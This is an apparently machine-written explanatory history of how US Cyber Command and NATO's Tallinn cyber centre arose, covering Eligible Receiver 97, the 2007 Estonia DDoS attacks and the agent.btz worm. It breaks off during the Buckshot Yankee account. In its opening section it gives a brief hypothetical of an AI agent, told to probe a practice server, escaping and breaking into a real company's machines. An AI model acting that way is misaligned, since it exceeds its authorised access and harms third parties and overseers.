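# The creation of military cyber commands after the 2007 Estonia attacks and Operation Buckshot Yankee

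## What did militaries do about computer networks before 2007?

In the spring of 2007, attackers flooded Estonia's public websites and banks with traffic. In 2008, a worm called agent.btz was found on classified networks of the US Department of Defense, and the clean-up became known as Operation Buckshot Yankee. Writers on cyber conflict routinely credit these incidents with the creation of two institutions: the cyber defence centre in Tallinn that serves NATO, and US Cyber Command, the American headquarters for military operations on computer networks. Dates and documents can help show whether the incidents started these changes or were catalysts that sped up or enlarged changes already under way. The distinction also matters for predicting how states will react when an AI system acting on its own breaks into a network. A state may respond by building AI capabilities for its armed forces,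 and the cyber commands are one of the few precedents for guessing whether it will.

### Terms and ranks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a server with traffic from many machines so that legitimate users cannot reach it. An attack on a bank, for example, stops customers from logging in but does not take their money. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, as the Internet worm of November 1988 did across what was then mainly a research network. An air-gapped network has no physical connection to the public internet. A headquarters might keep its war plans on such a network, but someone with a memory stick can still carry a program onto it.

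Cyber espionage means entering a network to copy information without disrupting it. An offensive cyber operation disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data, for example by deleting an air force's flight schedule an hour before take-off. Only copying the schedule would be espionage. Attribution is establishing who carried out an operation and on whose orders. This is hard when intruders route their traffic through other people's computers, because an intrusion traced to an American university may have started abroad. In an AI agent incident, an AI system acting with little supervision reaches or harms systems that nobody authorised it to touch. For example, an agent told to probe a practice server might find a way out and break into a real company's machines.

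Much of the argument over who should run network operations was about places in the hierarchy of American military headquarters. The armed services recruit, train and equip people, and combatant commands, at the top of the hierarchy, use those people in operations. Each combatant command has a four-star commander who answers to the Secretary of Defense. Some, like Pacific Command, cover a region, and others, like Strategic Command, which is best known for nuclear forces, cover a function. A sub-unified command is a standing joint headquarters under a combatant command. US Cyber Command was one, under Strategic Command, until 2018. A joint task force draws staff from several services for a particular job and can dissolve when the job ends.

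### An exercise and two intrusions

American officers were planning computer attacks by the mid-1990s. In 1994 Air Force planners preparing for an intervention in Haiti worked out how to tie up the country's telephone lines, which its air defence system used to communicate. A negotiated settlement made the operation unnecessary, but the plan impressed senior intelligence officers, and in 1995 the Air Force ordered the creation of the 609th squadron to attack and defend networks. The Army's signals intelligence brigade set up a small cyber warfare unit the same year, according to *Army Cyber Corps* (Anderson, 2025), a history by the branch's own historian.

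Network defence had fewer supporters. Kenneth Minihan, an Air Force general, had tried in several posts to interest colleagues in computer security, mostly without success. In February 1996 he became director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. He used the position to add a network intrusion to Eligible Receiver, a no-notice exercise that the Joint Staff ran each year.

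The exercise took place from 9 to 13 June 1997. About 25 NSA staff formed a red team to play the enemy, in this case North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. They simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines, based on known weaknesses, but their intrusions into military systems were real. Briefing slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* list the National Military Command Center and four combatant commands among the priority targets, and note that the red team used only commonly available hacking tools. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) draws on later releases to add a third phase, with a staged ship hijacking and hostage-taking. The organisers had set aside two weeks but stopped after four days. Staff at the targeted units had given out passwords over the telephone. Intrusion detection systems had worked, but reports of the break-ins arrived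 two weeks late.

The Joint Staff's greatest concern was organisational. Its officers wrote in the slides, "No structure or process exists to coordinate DoD defense". When they tried to assign recommendations, they found that responsibility was spread across so many organisations that none could take the lead. By November 1997 the services' operations deputies were considering whether to enlarge a response cell in the Joint Staff or give the job to an existing command or agency. Resistance to those options led to the idea of a new task force.

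No new structure was in place when a real intrusion began. From 1 to 26 February 1998, intruders probed Defense Department servers for a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. They used it to get in, planted a program to gather data and came back later to collect the results. Investigators, who code-named the episode Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions through universities and the United Arab Emirates at a time when American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Gulf. The Joint Staff's worst case was a coordinated strategic attack, but its analysts correctly thought ordinary hackers were the most likely culprits. On 26 February the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) served warrants on two sixteen-year-olds in California, and three weeks later Israeli police arrested a suspected mentor.

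Later in 1998, investigators uncovered a more serious intrusion, known as Moonlight Maze. In the FBI's *MOONLIGHT MAZE* memorandum of that December, agents in Cincinnati described intruders who appeared to come from Russia, connected through the local university and took sensitive but unclassified files from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The intruders used a hijacked web server in London to attack more than a thousand American government and military systems, according to VICE's *New Evidence Links a 20-Year-Old Hack on the US Government*. Pentagon officials blamed a Russian state intelligence effort, but Russia's foreign intelligence service denied all knowledge of it, the technology journalist Rachel Chalmers reported.

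Accounts of the damage differ. Intelligence sources told Newsweek, in *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyberwar'*, that the stolen material could include classified naval codes. Pentagon officials said in FCW's *Russia hacking stories refuted* (1999) that no classified network had been breached. The FBI memorandum is consistent with the Pentagon's account, though it covers only one base. The word "cyberwar" in Newsweek's headline came from a remark by John Hamre, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, but the available evidence points to espionage.

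Officials who wanted more attention for network operations were already describing these events as wake-up calls in the 1990s, and the description is still used. However, Minihan included the intrusion in Eligible Receiver to persuade people of a conclusion he had already reached, so the alarm of 1997 was partly his doing. Solar Sunrise made the choice of a new structure more urgent, but that choice was already under discussion.

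### One task force becomes two headquarters

Soon after Solar Sunrise came to light, Hamre gathered about 30 people at the Pentagon and asked who was in charge. The job went to John Campbell, a fighter pilot whose Joint Staff division had monitored Eligible Receiver. In December 1998 he took command of the new Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense (JTF-CND), which at first reported directly to Hamre.

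Setting up the task force took months of bargaining because the services did not want an outside agency telling them how to run their networks. Their operations deputies preferred to put it in San Antonio, but it went to the Washington area after the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, offered a modern monitoring centre there. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Navy objected to the task force automatically gaining authority over a unit's systems at a certain level of alert, and to Air Force officers holding both of the top jobs. The task force, for which planners had allotted 19 posts, reached full capability in June 1999.

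The Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense stayed purely defensive on paper for about a month. By January 1999, the Joint Chiefs had agreed that it would move under Space Command and take on attack as well. *US Cyber Command's First Decade* (Warner, 2020) says the Clinton administration merged it with the military's "relative handful" of attack planners in 2000 to form the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Operations (JTF-CNO). The National Security Archive dates the name change to the end of 1999. Strategic Command inherited the unit when it absorbed Space Command in 2002.

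The Department of Defense set out its aims for computer networks most fully in the *Information Operations Roadmap* (2003), which Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved on 30 October. Its best-known instruction is that the department should "fight the net" as it would a weapons system. In practice this meant assuming that an enemy would damage the networks, and engineering them to lose capacity gradually instead of collapsing. The *Roadmap* also called for a dedicated force of network defenders, separate from system administrators, because administrators would always concentrate on day-to-day operations.

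The plan, written more than three years before the attacks on Estonia, also called for making computer network attack "a reliable warfighting capability" and giving Strategic Command authority over the forces that would carry it out. It acknowledged that much remained unsettled: what degree of tampering with data counts as an attack, whether American forces could strike through the computers of unwitting third parties, and how sure the government must be of an attack's origin before responding in kind. It is hard to judge how far the offensive plans went because, as *Rumsfeld's Roadmap to Propaganda* (Adair, 2006) notes, the sections on network attack were still redacted when the National Security Archive published the document in January 2006.

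In the *National Military Strategy* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the armed forces must be able to operate across the "air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains of the battlespace". Warner, a historian of the command, treats this as recognition that states could use force against one another through digital systems. One sentence is thin support for that reading, since the surrounding passage covers threats to networks alongside missiles, weapons of mass destruction and the clean-up after an attack. The idea was also nearly a decade old. An Air Force doctrine writer had argued in 1995 that information was a realm of operations comparable to air. Naval officers had been sceptical, and one of them thought fighting in cyberspace was impossible.

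Rumsfeld split the joint unit in the same year. The Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations (JTF-GNO), under the director of DISA, took over defence, and the Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare (JFCC-NW), under the director of the NSA, planned offensive operations. Each director, a three-star officer, now ran both an agency and a military headquarters.

| Headquarters | Years | Task | Reported to |
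|---|---|---|---|
| JTF-CND | 1998–2000 | Defence | Deputy Secretary of Defense, then Space Command |
| JTF-CNO | 2000–2004 | Defence and attack | Space Command, then Strategic Command from 2002 |
| JTF-GNO | 2004–2010 | Defence | Strategic Command |
| JFCC-NW | 2004–2010 | Planning of attack | Strategic Command |

Warner gives an administrative reason for separating network attack and defence, which the Pentagon had joined four years earlier. The arrangement kept both under one combatant commander while giving each room to develop. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had also made commanders more dependent on their networks, which strengthened the case for a headquarters devoted solely to defending them. The location of skilled people probably mattered at least as much, since DISA ran the networks that needed defending and the NSA knew how to get into foreign ones. The split did not fit well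 with the roadmap, which had called for closely integrated attack and defence, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates later reversed it by merging the two headquarters into US Cyber Command.

### The standing of network defenders

Reorganisation did little for the people who kept the networks secure. In the American services, promotion and prestige go to warfighters, and communications and computing counted as support. Signals intelligence units, which hunted intruders and planned attacks, found it fairly easy to present their work as combat, but this was harder for staff who managed passwords and installed software patches.

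The commander of the 609th squadron, Walter Rhoads, recalled that it spent most of its mission time on offence, and its members had to work in defence before they could move up to offence. At an Air Force exercise in 1998, the squadron's attackers overwhelmed its defenders and downloaded the air tasking order, the schedule for the day's flying, before headquarters had sent it out. A National Research Council committee that watched the exercise thought the squadron had its priorities backwards. The committee argued that defence was harder and more critical, and that the NSA required people to have experience of breaking codes before it let them design any.

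The same attitude shaped JTF-CND. Jay Healey, an Air Force intelligence officer, noted in October 1998 that the services had strongly resisted giving it the job of preventing intrusions. They wanted a unit that fought intruders, with pilots and combat officers filling most of its posts and DISA supplying the technical knowledge. A year later, the head of its operations division said, "We don't fix computers." Yet fixing computers offered most of the protection. In 1999, Air Force investigators reviewed the previous year's most serious intrusions and traced the majority to units that had ignored security policy or published warnings. They found that only 13 percent were definitely unpreventable.

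Funding and career prospects in network defence reflected its low status. A department-wide programme to coordinate the protection of information systems began in 1998 with approval for at least 30 staff, but by 2001 it had never filled more than 16 posts at once. The Army's emergency response teams took their priorities from one command and their operational orders from another. Anderson adds that the Signal Corps, which ran the networks, tended to see aggressive defence as a threat to keeping them running. In 2006 the Army abolished its information operations career field and put its network engineers back under "operations support".

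### Early 2007

By the start of 2007, the United States had a defensive and an offensive headquarters for computer networks, both under Strategic Command. The defense secretary had issued a roadmap for this work, and military doctrine had a term for it. The Navy had opened a Cyber Defense Operations Command in January 2006. That July, the Air Force renamed one of its wings the 67th Network Warfare Wing and explicitly added attack to its duties. In November, it announced plans for a major command for cyberspace, alongside those for space and air combat. The attacks on Estonia began five months later. Estonia's government had proposed a NATO cyber defence centre in 2004. U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) traces the command's origins from the 1997 exercise through the task forces, without mentioning the 2008 worm.

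No officer below the head of Strategic Command had charge of both attack and defence. In 2003 Strategic Command could direct the services' network defenders but had no formal relationship with the defence agencies, which ran large networks. Each service organised and trained its network forces in its own way, so a commander who asked for help could not be sure what kind of force would arrive. The legal questions in the roadmap, about attribution and the use of force, would have caused difficulty in any crisis. The offensive side was small. Even in 2008 the Army's network warfare battalion had close to 200 members.

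## Did the 2007 attacks on Estonia create NATO's cyber defence centre?

Estonia proposed a NATO cyber defence centre about three years before attackers began flooding the country's websites and banks in April 2007. The centre opened in Tallinn a year after the attacks, and reporters at the time linked the two events. AFP's *NATO launches cyber defence centre in Estonia* (2008) called the choice of Estonia "no accident", citing its experience of a "cyber-war" as well as its technology industry.

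### Three weeks of floods

The dispute began over a two-metre bronze statue of a soldier, which had stood in central Tallinn since 1947 as a Soviet memorial to the victory over Nazi Germany. By the mid-2000s the site had become a rallying point for extremists, and in early 2007 the Estonian government announced that it would move the statue, and the war graves beside it, to a military cemetery. Russia's government objected fiercely. On 26 April about a thousand people gathered in protest, and two nights of rioting followed. Police arrested 1,300 people, about a hundred people were injured and one died. Tikk, Kaska and Vihul (2010) give the fullest account of the cyberattacks that followed in *International Cyber Incidents*, which they wrote for the cyber defence centre in Tallinn and which relies heavily on the defenders' own daily reports.

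The attackers started late on 27 April with very simple tools. Posts on Russian-language forums explained how to flood Estonian servers with pings, the short messages one computer sends to check whether another is reachable. Anyone with a Windows computer could type the command, and forum users could soon download a small script that repeated it automatically. Others used slightly more skill to send malformed requests to the websites of ministries and news organisations. Hillar Aarelaid, the head of Estonia's computer emergency response team (CERT-EE), spoke of "cyber riots". Administrators dealt with most of this first traffic easily.

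From 30 April the attackers also used botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Forum users discussed how to pay to rent them. Traffic stayed above normal until 18 May, with peaks on 4, 9–10, 15 and 18 May. Some of the timing was plainly political. The attacks grew by about 150 percent at 11 p.m. on 8 May, which was midnight in Moscow and the start of Victory Day, when Russia celebrates the defeat of Nazi Germany. On 9 May, floods of traffic shut down as many as 58 sites at once.

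The attackers targeted the parliament, the president, the prime minister and every ministry except the Ministry of Culture, along with news sites and internet providers. An intruder posted a forged apology from the prime minister, in Russian, on his party's website. Floods of traffic aimed at domain name servers, which translate web addresses into numeric ones, briefly interrupted service in parts of the country. Some callers briefly could not reach the emergency number, 112. A few targets were probably mistakes, such as a commercial directory at ee.ee that the attackers seem to have taken for a state site. They did not attack the systems that run power and transport.

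The bank outages probably affected the most people, since about 95 percent of Estonian banking took place electronically. Hansapank, the largest bank, lost its online service for about an hour and a half on 9 May and about two hours on 10 May. SEB Eesti Ühispank, the second largest, was offline for an hour and a half on 15 May, and for longer for customers abroad.

Both banks and the government coped partly by restricting access from abroad. This worked because nearly all the hostile traffic came from other countries, while most of the genuine users were in Estonia. The country also had only a few connections to the outside world, as Crocker (2007) pointed out in *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks*, a briefing for ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. But Estonians abroad lost access to public services, and foreign reporters, few of whom had offices in Tallinn, could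 not reach the government's online briefing room during the worst of the crisis.

By 9–10 May, engineers had also expanded the capacity of government networks to several times its usual level, and their filters improved as they learned to recognise the hostile traffic. The police replaced their website with a single plain page. Finland's emergency response team put the Estonians in touch with service providers elsewhere who could cut off attacking machines. A botnet of about 85,000 computers flooded government sites from noon to midnight on 15 May but caused them no serious trouble.

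### A small attack on a small country

According to NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, many people regard the episode as the first major act of cyber warfare. The measured attacks were much less dramatic than that description suggests. The best public data came from Arbor Networks, a security company that claimed to monitor 80 percent of the world's internet traffic. Its researcher Jose Nazario counted 128 separate attacks on Estonian addresses in two weeks, most of them ping floods. Many lasted less than an hour, though a few lasted more than ten and a half hours, according to *Estonia Under Russian Cyber Attack?*, an internetnews.com report from the time.

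The largest of these floods carried 90 megabits per second, according to ITPro's *DDoS attacks on Estonia "not from Kremlin"*. The article also repeats the company's comparison with downloading Windows XP every six seconds. That comparison overstates the flow roughly eightfold, probably because someone confused megabits with megabytes.

Nazario told Vamosi (2007), in *Cyberattack in Estonia*, that the attacks measured 100 or 200 megabits per second, on the low side of average for the providers his company surveyed. He thought the motive was more unusual than the size, because nobody was demanding money. By Crocker's figures, attackers had sent between 2 and 8 gigabits per second at domain name servers in early 2006. In *Measuring Global Denial of Service Attacks*, Nazario (2009) gave a figure of about 25 gigabits per second for two attacks that a single provider had reported in his 2007 data,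 more than a hundred times what he had measured in Estonia.

Woodcock (2007), writing to a mailing list for network operators, gave a much higher estimate of four million packets per second. Even at only 64 bytes per packet, that is about two gigabits per second, or ten times Nazario's upper figure. Arbor may have seen only part of the traffic, or Woodcock may have been describing a short peak. The gap does not change the comparison much, because operators of large networks had already seen attacks of either size. A reply on the same list (2007) gave counts from one provider that had recorded 82 attacks above Woodcock's rate.

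Estonian networks were not large. At the peak, traffic from abroad to government institutions was nearly 400 times its normal level, partly because normal traffic was low. *Who Cyber Smacked Estonia* (Waterman, 2007) reports that Mike Witt of the US government's computer emergency team called the attack significant for the Estonian government but not in technical scale.

No reliable figure exists for the total loss. Companies did not publish their losses, and Tikk and colleagues could not verify a claim that a one-hour outage had cost at least $1 million. The attacks hurt banks and small firms that depended on email and the web. The only sum in a court judgment was about €2,820, for attacks on a single party's server, while rioters did about €4.5 million of damage in the streets. The attackers did not disrupt any vital databases. The campaign was a mild offensive cyber operation, and services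 returned once the traffic stopped or filters blocked it.

### Who was responsible?

Estonian officials accused Russia and said that some of the traffic had come from computers in the Kremlin. Moscow denied any involvement. Tikk and colleagues confirm that a few of the early addresses belonged to Russian state institutions. However, attackers can forge addresses and hijack machines, and Estonian authorities counted attacking computers in 178 countries, so an address at a state institution does not prove that the state was involved.

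Technical analysts outside Estonia mostly doubted that the Russian state had run the operation. *Political DDoS around the world* (Nazario, 2008) found botnets and manual coordination through Russian-language forums, but no evidence that the Russian authorities had orchestrated either. Bruce Brody, a former senior US cybersecurity official, told Waterman that analysts in government and industry generally thought no state was behind the attacks. He considered the attacks too crude for a major power. That argument is weaker than Nazario's, since a state might choose crude methods because they are easy to disown.

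The case for state involvement rests on the later waves. Tikk and colleagues saw signs of central control in them, including precise timing and a need for money and expertise that ordinary protesters would lack. *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia* (Ottis, 2008) went further, arguing that there were some direct and many indirect indications of state support. It drew on the economic, political and media pressure that Russia was applying to Estonia at the same time. But coordination and money do not require a government, since botnets were for rent and forum users openly discussed how to pay for them. Rain Ottis had better access than most, having run the cyber defence section of an Estonian military training centre during the attacks and joined the defence ministry's analysis. His later paper, *A Systematic Approach to Offensive Volunteer Cyber Militia* (Ottis, 2011), described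 the prevailing view as blaming activists who supported Russian policy.

The criminal investigation might have settled more, but it soon stalled. On 10 May Estonian prosecutors sent Russia a list of addresses and forum users and asked for help identifying them. Russia refused at the end of June, saying that the treaty between the two countries did not cover this kind of surveillance. That reading of the treaty was legally arguable, but Russian prosecutors had granted similar requests before. Lauri Almann, the senior civil servant at Estonia's defence ministry, complained in Nextgov's *Cybersecurity's new world order* (2008) that Russia had also left the attack instructions online.

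Estonia's own laws were also an obstacle. Computer crimes generally carried a maximum of one year in prison, but investigators could collect most communications data only for crimes that carried at least three years. They could ask a judge about one message at a time, which was of little use against millions of messages.

Konstantin Goloskokov, a "commissar" of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi, later claimed a part in the attacks. Nashi activists had also besieged the Estonian embassy in Moscow. In March 2009 Sergei Markov, a member of the Russian parliament from the ruling party, said that his assistant had carried out the attacks as part of "a reaction from civil society". The methods they described match only part of what happened, and a political activist has reasons to boast, so these claims do little more than support what the forums already indicated.

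By the summer of 2009, only Dmitri Galushkevich, a student in Tallinn, had been convicted over the attacks. He had flooded the website of the prime minister's Reform Party with pings, and a court fined him 17,500 kroons (about €1,120). So the evidence that volunteers took part is strong, and Russia clearly did little to help find them, but no one has proved that any Russian official organised or paid for the botnets. The Tallinn centre, CCDCOE, names a "group of hackers from around the world" as the suspected actor in its legal reference page, *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*.

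### The plan that existed before the attacks

In its own history, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) dates Estonia's proposal for the centre to 2004, just after the country joined the alliance. It dates the concept's approval by Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters responsible for doctrine, training and new capabilities, to 2006. An outside account from the month of the founding supports the early date, which helps because an institution has some reason to present itself as far-sighted. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO Creates Cyber Defense Center in Estonia* puts the proposal as far back as 2003. The same article also credits Estonia with launching the initiative "a year ago", just after the attacks, which suggests how easily the earlier history was overlooked.

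| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2002 | NATO starts a programme to protect its own networks |
| 2003 or 2004 | Estonia proposes the centre |
| 2006 | Allied Command Transformation approves the concept |
| November 2006 | NATO leaders in Riga list cyber attacks among the threats to the alliance |
| April–May 2007 | Attackers flood Estonian websites and banks |
| October 2007 | NATO completes an assessment of its cyber defences |
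| January 2008 | NATO approves a cyber defence policy |
| 14 May 2008 | Seven states found the centre |
| October 2008 | NATO's governing council accredits it |

People also seem to have been working on the centre already when the attacks began. Tikk and colleagues cite situation reports from a "CCD COE Activation Team" inside the Estonian armed forces, the earliest dated 30 April 2007, three days after the first flood. They compiled their references in 2010, so the label could be a later one. But there is no obvious reason to invent an activation team afterwards, and the timing fits because NATO had approved the centre's concept the year before. Some of the people who would staff the centre were apparently recording the attacks that later accounts treat as its cause.

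The attacks therefore cannot have started the project, but they could still have affected whether it succeeded. The host of a NATO centre of excellence has to find other governments willing to send specialists and share the costs, because the alliance as a whole does not provide the staff and budget. After 2006 Estonia mainly still needed these partners, and a small new member with an unusual interest in computer security might have had trouble finding them. The attacks gave other defence ministries a concrete example of cyberattacks on an ally. CCDCOE describes them as a wake-up call for other nations and for the alliance.

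Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain joined Estonia as founders. The centre's first staff numbered 30, half of them from the founding states. The Register's *NATO primes cyber defence centre in Estonia* noted that the United States agreed only to send an observer. The published accounts do not establish which of the six had shown interest before April 2007, so one can only guess how much the attacks helped to recruit them.

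According to The Register, NATO already had nine other centres of excellence when the Tallinn centre opened, on subjects such as naval mine warfare and defence against chemical weapons. Founding one was fairly routine and did not require a dramatic attack. The Tallinn centre would probably have opened in some form anyway, perhaps a year or two later and with fewer sponsors. The attacks fit the definition of a catalyst, and the dates rule out a stronger claim, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

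Estonia's standing rose after the attacks. The small country had spent years asking allies to take cyber defence seriously, and it could now speak from experience. Five years later, the trade journal Network Security (2012) suggested that Estonia may in some ways have benefited from the attacks. In September 2009 the Estonian president opened a conference at the centre on the law and policy of cyber conflict. That November, according to CCDCOE, the centre signed a technical agreement with SEB, the group that owned one of the banks that had gone offline.

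### A centre without forces

The Tallinn centre has no authority over troops or over anyone's networks, though its name and military setting sometimes lead people to mistake it for a NATO cyber force. Its member states pay for it and supply its staff. An Estonian chairs the committee that approves its budget and annual programme, and each sponsoring state has one voting representative on it. Countries outside NATO can also take part. By 2026 the centre had 39 member nations and still described itself as separate from NATO's command structure and not an operational unit.

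The centre conducts research, training and exercises. Since 2010 it has run Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams of specialists defend simulated networks against live attacks. The networks include ordinary office computers, military systems and critical infrastructure. Participants also have to make strategic decisions, give legal advice and deal with the press while the attack continues. Estonian officials faced these difficulties in 2007, when they had to decide whether they faced a crime or a military attack and lost some of their channels to foreign reporters. The centre also holds an annual conference, CyCon, and since January 2018 it has coordinated cyber defence education and training across NATO.

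The centre's best-known research is the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations, work that a new command would be unlikely to do. Eurasia Daily Monitor reported in 2008 that the centre would give expert advice in emergencies as well as in ordinary times, but giving advice is different from having the power to direct a response. So even if the attacks were decisive, they produced a school and a research institute, not a military headquarters like those the United States was building.

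### NATO's own policy

The attacks had a more direct effect on NATO's policy for its members. Before 2007 the alliance concentrated on protecting its own encrypted systems. In 2002 it had started a cyber defence programme and a team to respond to incidents on NATO networks. This work did not cover attacks on an Estonian bank or newspaper, so the alliance had no prepared way to help. NATO asked the US emergency response team for assistance, and observers from NATO and the United States visited Estonia from 8 to 10 May.

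After the attacks NATO moved quickly by its own standards. It finished a review of its defences in October 2007, partly in light of Estonia's experience, and approved a cyber defence policy in January 2008. At their Bucharest summit that April, NATO leaders announced that the alliance would provide a capability to help members counter a cyber attack on request. A new Cyber Defence Management Authority took charge of protection across NATO's systems and could support individual members, but national governments remained responsible for their own networks. These steps are better evidence of the attacks' influence than the centre is, because they came within a year and addressed the specific gap that the attacks had exposed. The warning from Riga in November 2006 had already covered the long-term protection of information systems, but helping a member under attack was a considerable extension.

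NATO did not treat the attacks as a reason for collective defence under Article 5 of its founding treaty, which commits each member to regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Some Estonian politicians compared them to military action in the first days, but according to Tikk and colleagues the government never seriously considered invoking Article 5. The defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, said that no NATO defence minister at the time would call a cyber attack a clear military action. Estonia handled the attacks as a crime. It probably could not have persuaded its allies to treat them as an armed attack, because the outages were temporary, there was no physical damage and there was no proof that a state was involved.

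The alliance took a formal position seven years after the attacks. At the Wales summit in September 2014, NATO leaders declared that cyber defence was part of collective defence and that a cyber attack could lead to the use of Article 5. They set no threshold, so the North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a seat, would decide case by case. This leaves attackers unsure how far they can go and victims unsure how much help they will get. By 2014 Russia had annexed Crimea and its relations with the alliance had broken down, so the attacks on Estonia can explain only part of the decision.

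At the Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations alongside land, sea and air, which required military planners to include networks in their plans and exercises. NATO leaders later agreed to set up a Cyberspace Operations Centre at the alliance's military headquarters near Mons in Belgium. The centre tracks activity on networks for commanders and coordinates operations on them. For offensive operations, NATO depends on members that volunteer their own cyber capabilities and keep control of them. The Mons centre, set up more than a decade after the attacks, belongs to NATO's command structure, unlike the Tallinn centre.

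NATO has continued to expand its cyber defences. At the 2024 Washington summit, its leaders agreed to create an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, also at the military headquarters, to bring together civilian and military staff and industry experts. At The Hague in June 2025, members committed to spending 5 percent of national income on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of this is reserved for a broad category that includes defending networks and protecting infrastructure. Because the category also covers many other things, the commitment can't be used to work out how much any government will spend on cyber defence.

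### What Estonia built for itself

Estonia's first domestic response was mostly civilian. In February 2008 its parliament amended the criminal code to raise the penalties for computer crimes and make surveillance easier for investigators, which removed the obstacle that had hampered the 2007 investigation. It also extended the definition of terrorism to cyber attacks with terrorist aims, such as coercing the state or seriously terrorising the population. In May the government adopted a national cyber security strategy, with the defence ministry leading the work of six ministries. Most of its measures concerned security standards, training, legislation and cooperation with other countries. Tikk and colleagues write that the attacks "accelerated" the strategy, which again presents the attacks as a catalyst.

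Later attacks give some idea of how well Estonia's civilian defences have held up. In September 2023 attackers flooded twenty Estonian websites with traffic, but most kept working, according to *September was a month of denial-of-service attacks in Estonian cyberspace* (2023) by RIA, the state authority for government information systems. The Tallinn centre's own website was among those involved in the worst day's incidents. In March 2024 attackers directed what officials called the largest wave of such attacks in the country's history at twenty government sites. Odessa Journal's *Estonia experienced its largest cyberattack in the country's history* relayed that existing countermeasures kept the effects minor. Protection against this kind of attack has improved everywhere since 2007, so Estonia's own policies deserve only part of the credit.

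The volunteer unit is most closely connected to the experience of 2007. During the attacks CERT-EE had relied, largely through personal contacts, on specialists from companies and public bodies who worked around the clock. Estonia already had a volunteer military organisation, the Defence League, and in 2011 the government established a Cyber Defence Unit within it. Members keep their ordinary jobs, often in banks, technology firms or government, and train together so that the state can call on them in a crisis. The state could not afford to employ so many specialists full time, and it had seen in 2007 that they would help when asked. Ottis wrote his doctoral thesis on the opposite case, in which volunteers gather on a forum to attack another country, and on how a defender might break up such a group.

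The Estonian Defence Forces did not form a Cyber Command until August 2018, eleven years after the attacks. The command runs and defends the military's computer and communications networks, and it brought previously divided work under one headquarters. The forces already had a cyber defence section before the attacks, which Ottis was running in 2007. By 2018 NATO had declared cyberspace a domain of operations, and several larger allies had their own cyber commands. Those developments explain the timing better than the 2007 attacks do.

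## What was agent.btz, and how did Operation Buckshot Yankee contain it?

In June 2008, a month after seven states founded the Tallinn centre, a worm turned up on the military computers of a NATO government. It had been circulating on the internet for months without causing much concern. The Finnish security company F-Secure named it agent.btz because agent.bty was already taken. In October, NSA analysts found the worm on classified American networks, and the operation to remove it, Buckshot Yankee, took more than a year. Much of what the public knows about the operation comes from *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post article published that December. It draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and other people who knew about the operation, many of whom Nakashima does not name.

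### How the worm spread

Agent.btz spread through a Windows feature called autorun. When someone plugged in a removable drive, Windows looked for a file named autorun.inf and followed the instructions in it, such as starting a program. According to MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, the worm copied itself onto removable drives connected to an infected computer and added an autorun.inf file with an instruction to run the copy. The next computer to read the drive became infected without anyone opening a file or clicking on anything, and it then infected other drives that people plugged into it.

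On each new computer, the worm recorded the user's name and the network addresses of the machine and the servers it relied on. It also sent out signals, called beacons, to find a master computer, and tried to download an encrypted program from a fixed internet address. To steal documents, it needed instructions on which files to take and how to send them. Without a reply, it could do little except copy itself and record details about the computers it infected.

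The worm infected two classified networks, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), which carries secret material for the Defense and State departments, and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which carries top-secret intelligence. Such networks are typically air-gapped, but the people who work on them still have to move files in and out. In Iraq and Afghanistan, many officers relied on thumb drives to download combat imagery and share reports after operations, and the worm could cross an air gap on those drives.

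The networks' separation from the internet was much more useful against the beacons, because a signal from inside a separate network has no ordinary route to a server on the internet. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes both networks as having "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet, so the separation was not quite absolute. Even so, an outsider would have struggled to send the worm instructions, or even to learn that it had reached a classified network.

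Information could also have left on the drives themselves. In 2014 Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky, a Moscow security company, reported that the worm created a file called thumb.dd on every USB drive connected to an infected machine. The file held details of the computer and a log of the worm's activity, for cases where the worm could not send them over the internet. If someone plugged the drive into another infected computer, the worm copied the file onto that machine. If a drive went from a classified computer to an infected one with an internet connection, it could have carried a technical description of the classified system across the air gap.

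Gostev found that a later espionage program, Red October, searched USB drives for these files, so its developers evidently thought they were worth having. But the files contained addresses and logs rather than the battle plans that officials were worried about, and Gostev does not claim that anyone collected one from the American networks.

### From discovery to a test in one weekend

A young analyst on the NSA's Advanced Networks Operations team noticed the worm's beacons coming from inside the secret network, and after a few days of investigation the team concluded that the breach was serious. The NSA had assembled the team in 2006 to hunt for suspicious activity on the government's secure networks, so some officials had evidently stopped relying on the air gap two years before agent.btz crossed it.

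The danger of removable drives was also already known. Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008) quotes a memo of 11 September 2008 in which General Walter Sharp, the commander of US forces in Korea, told his staff to reduce the risk from small storage devices, including their improper use between the unclassified and secret networks. His main concern was classified information getting out, but using drives this way also let the worm in.

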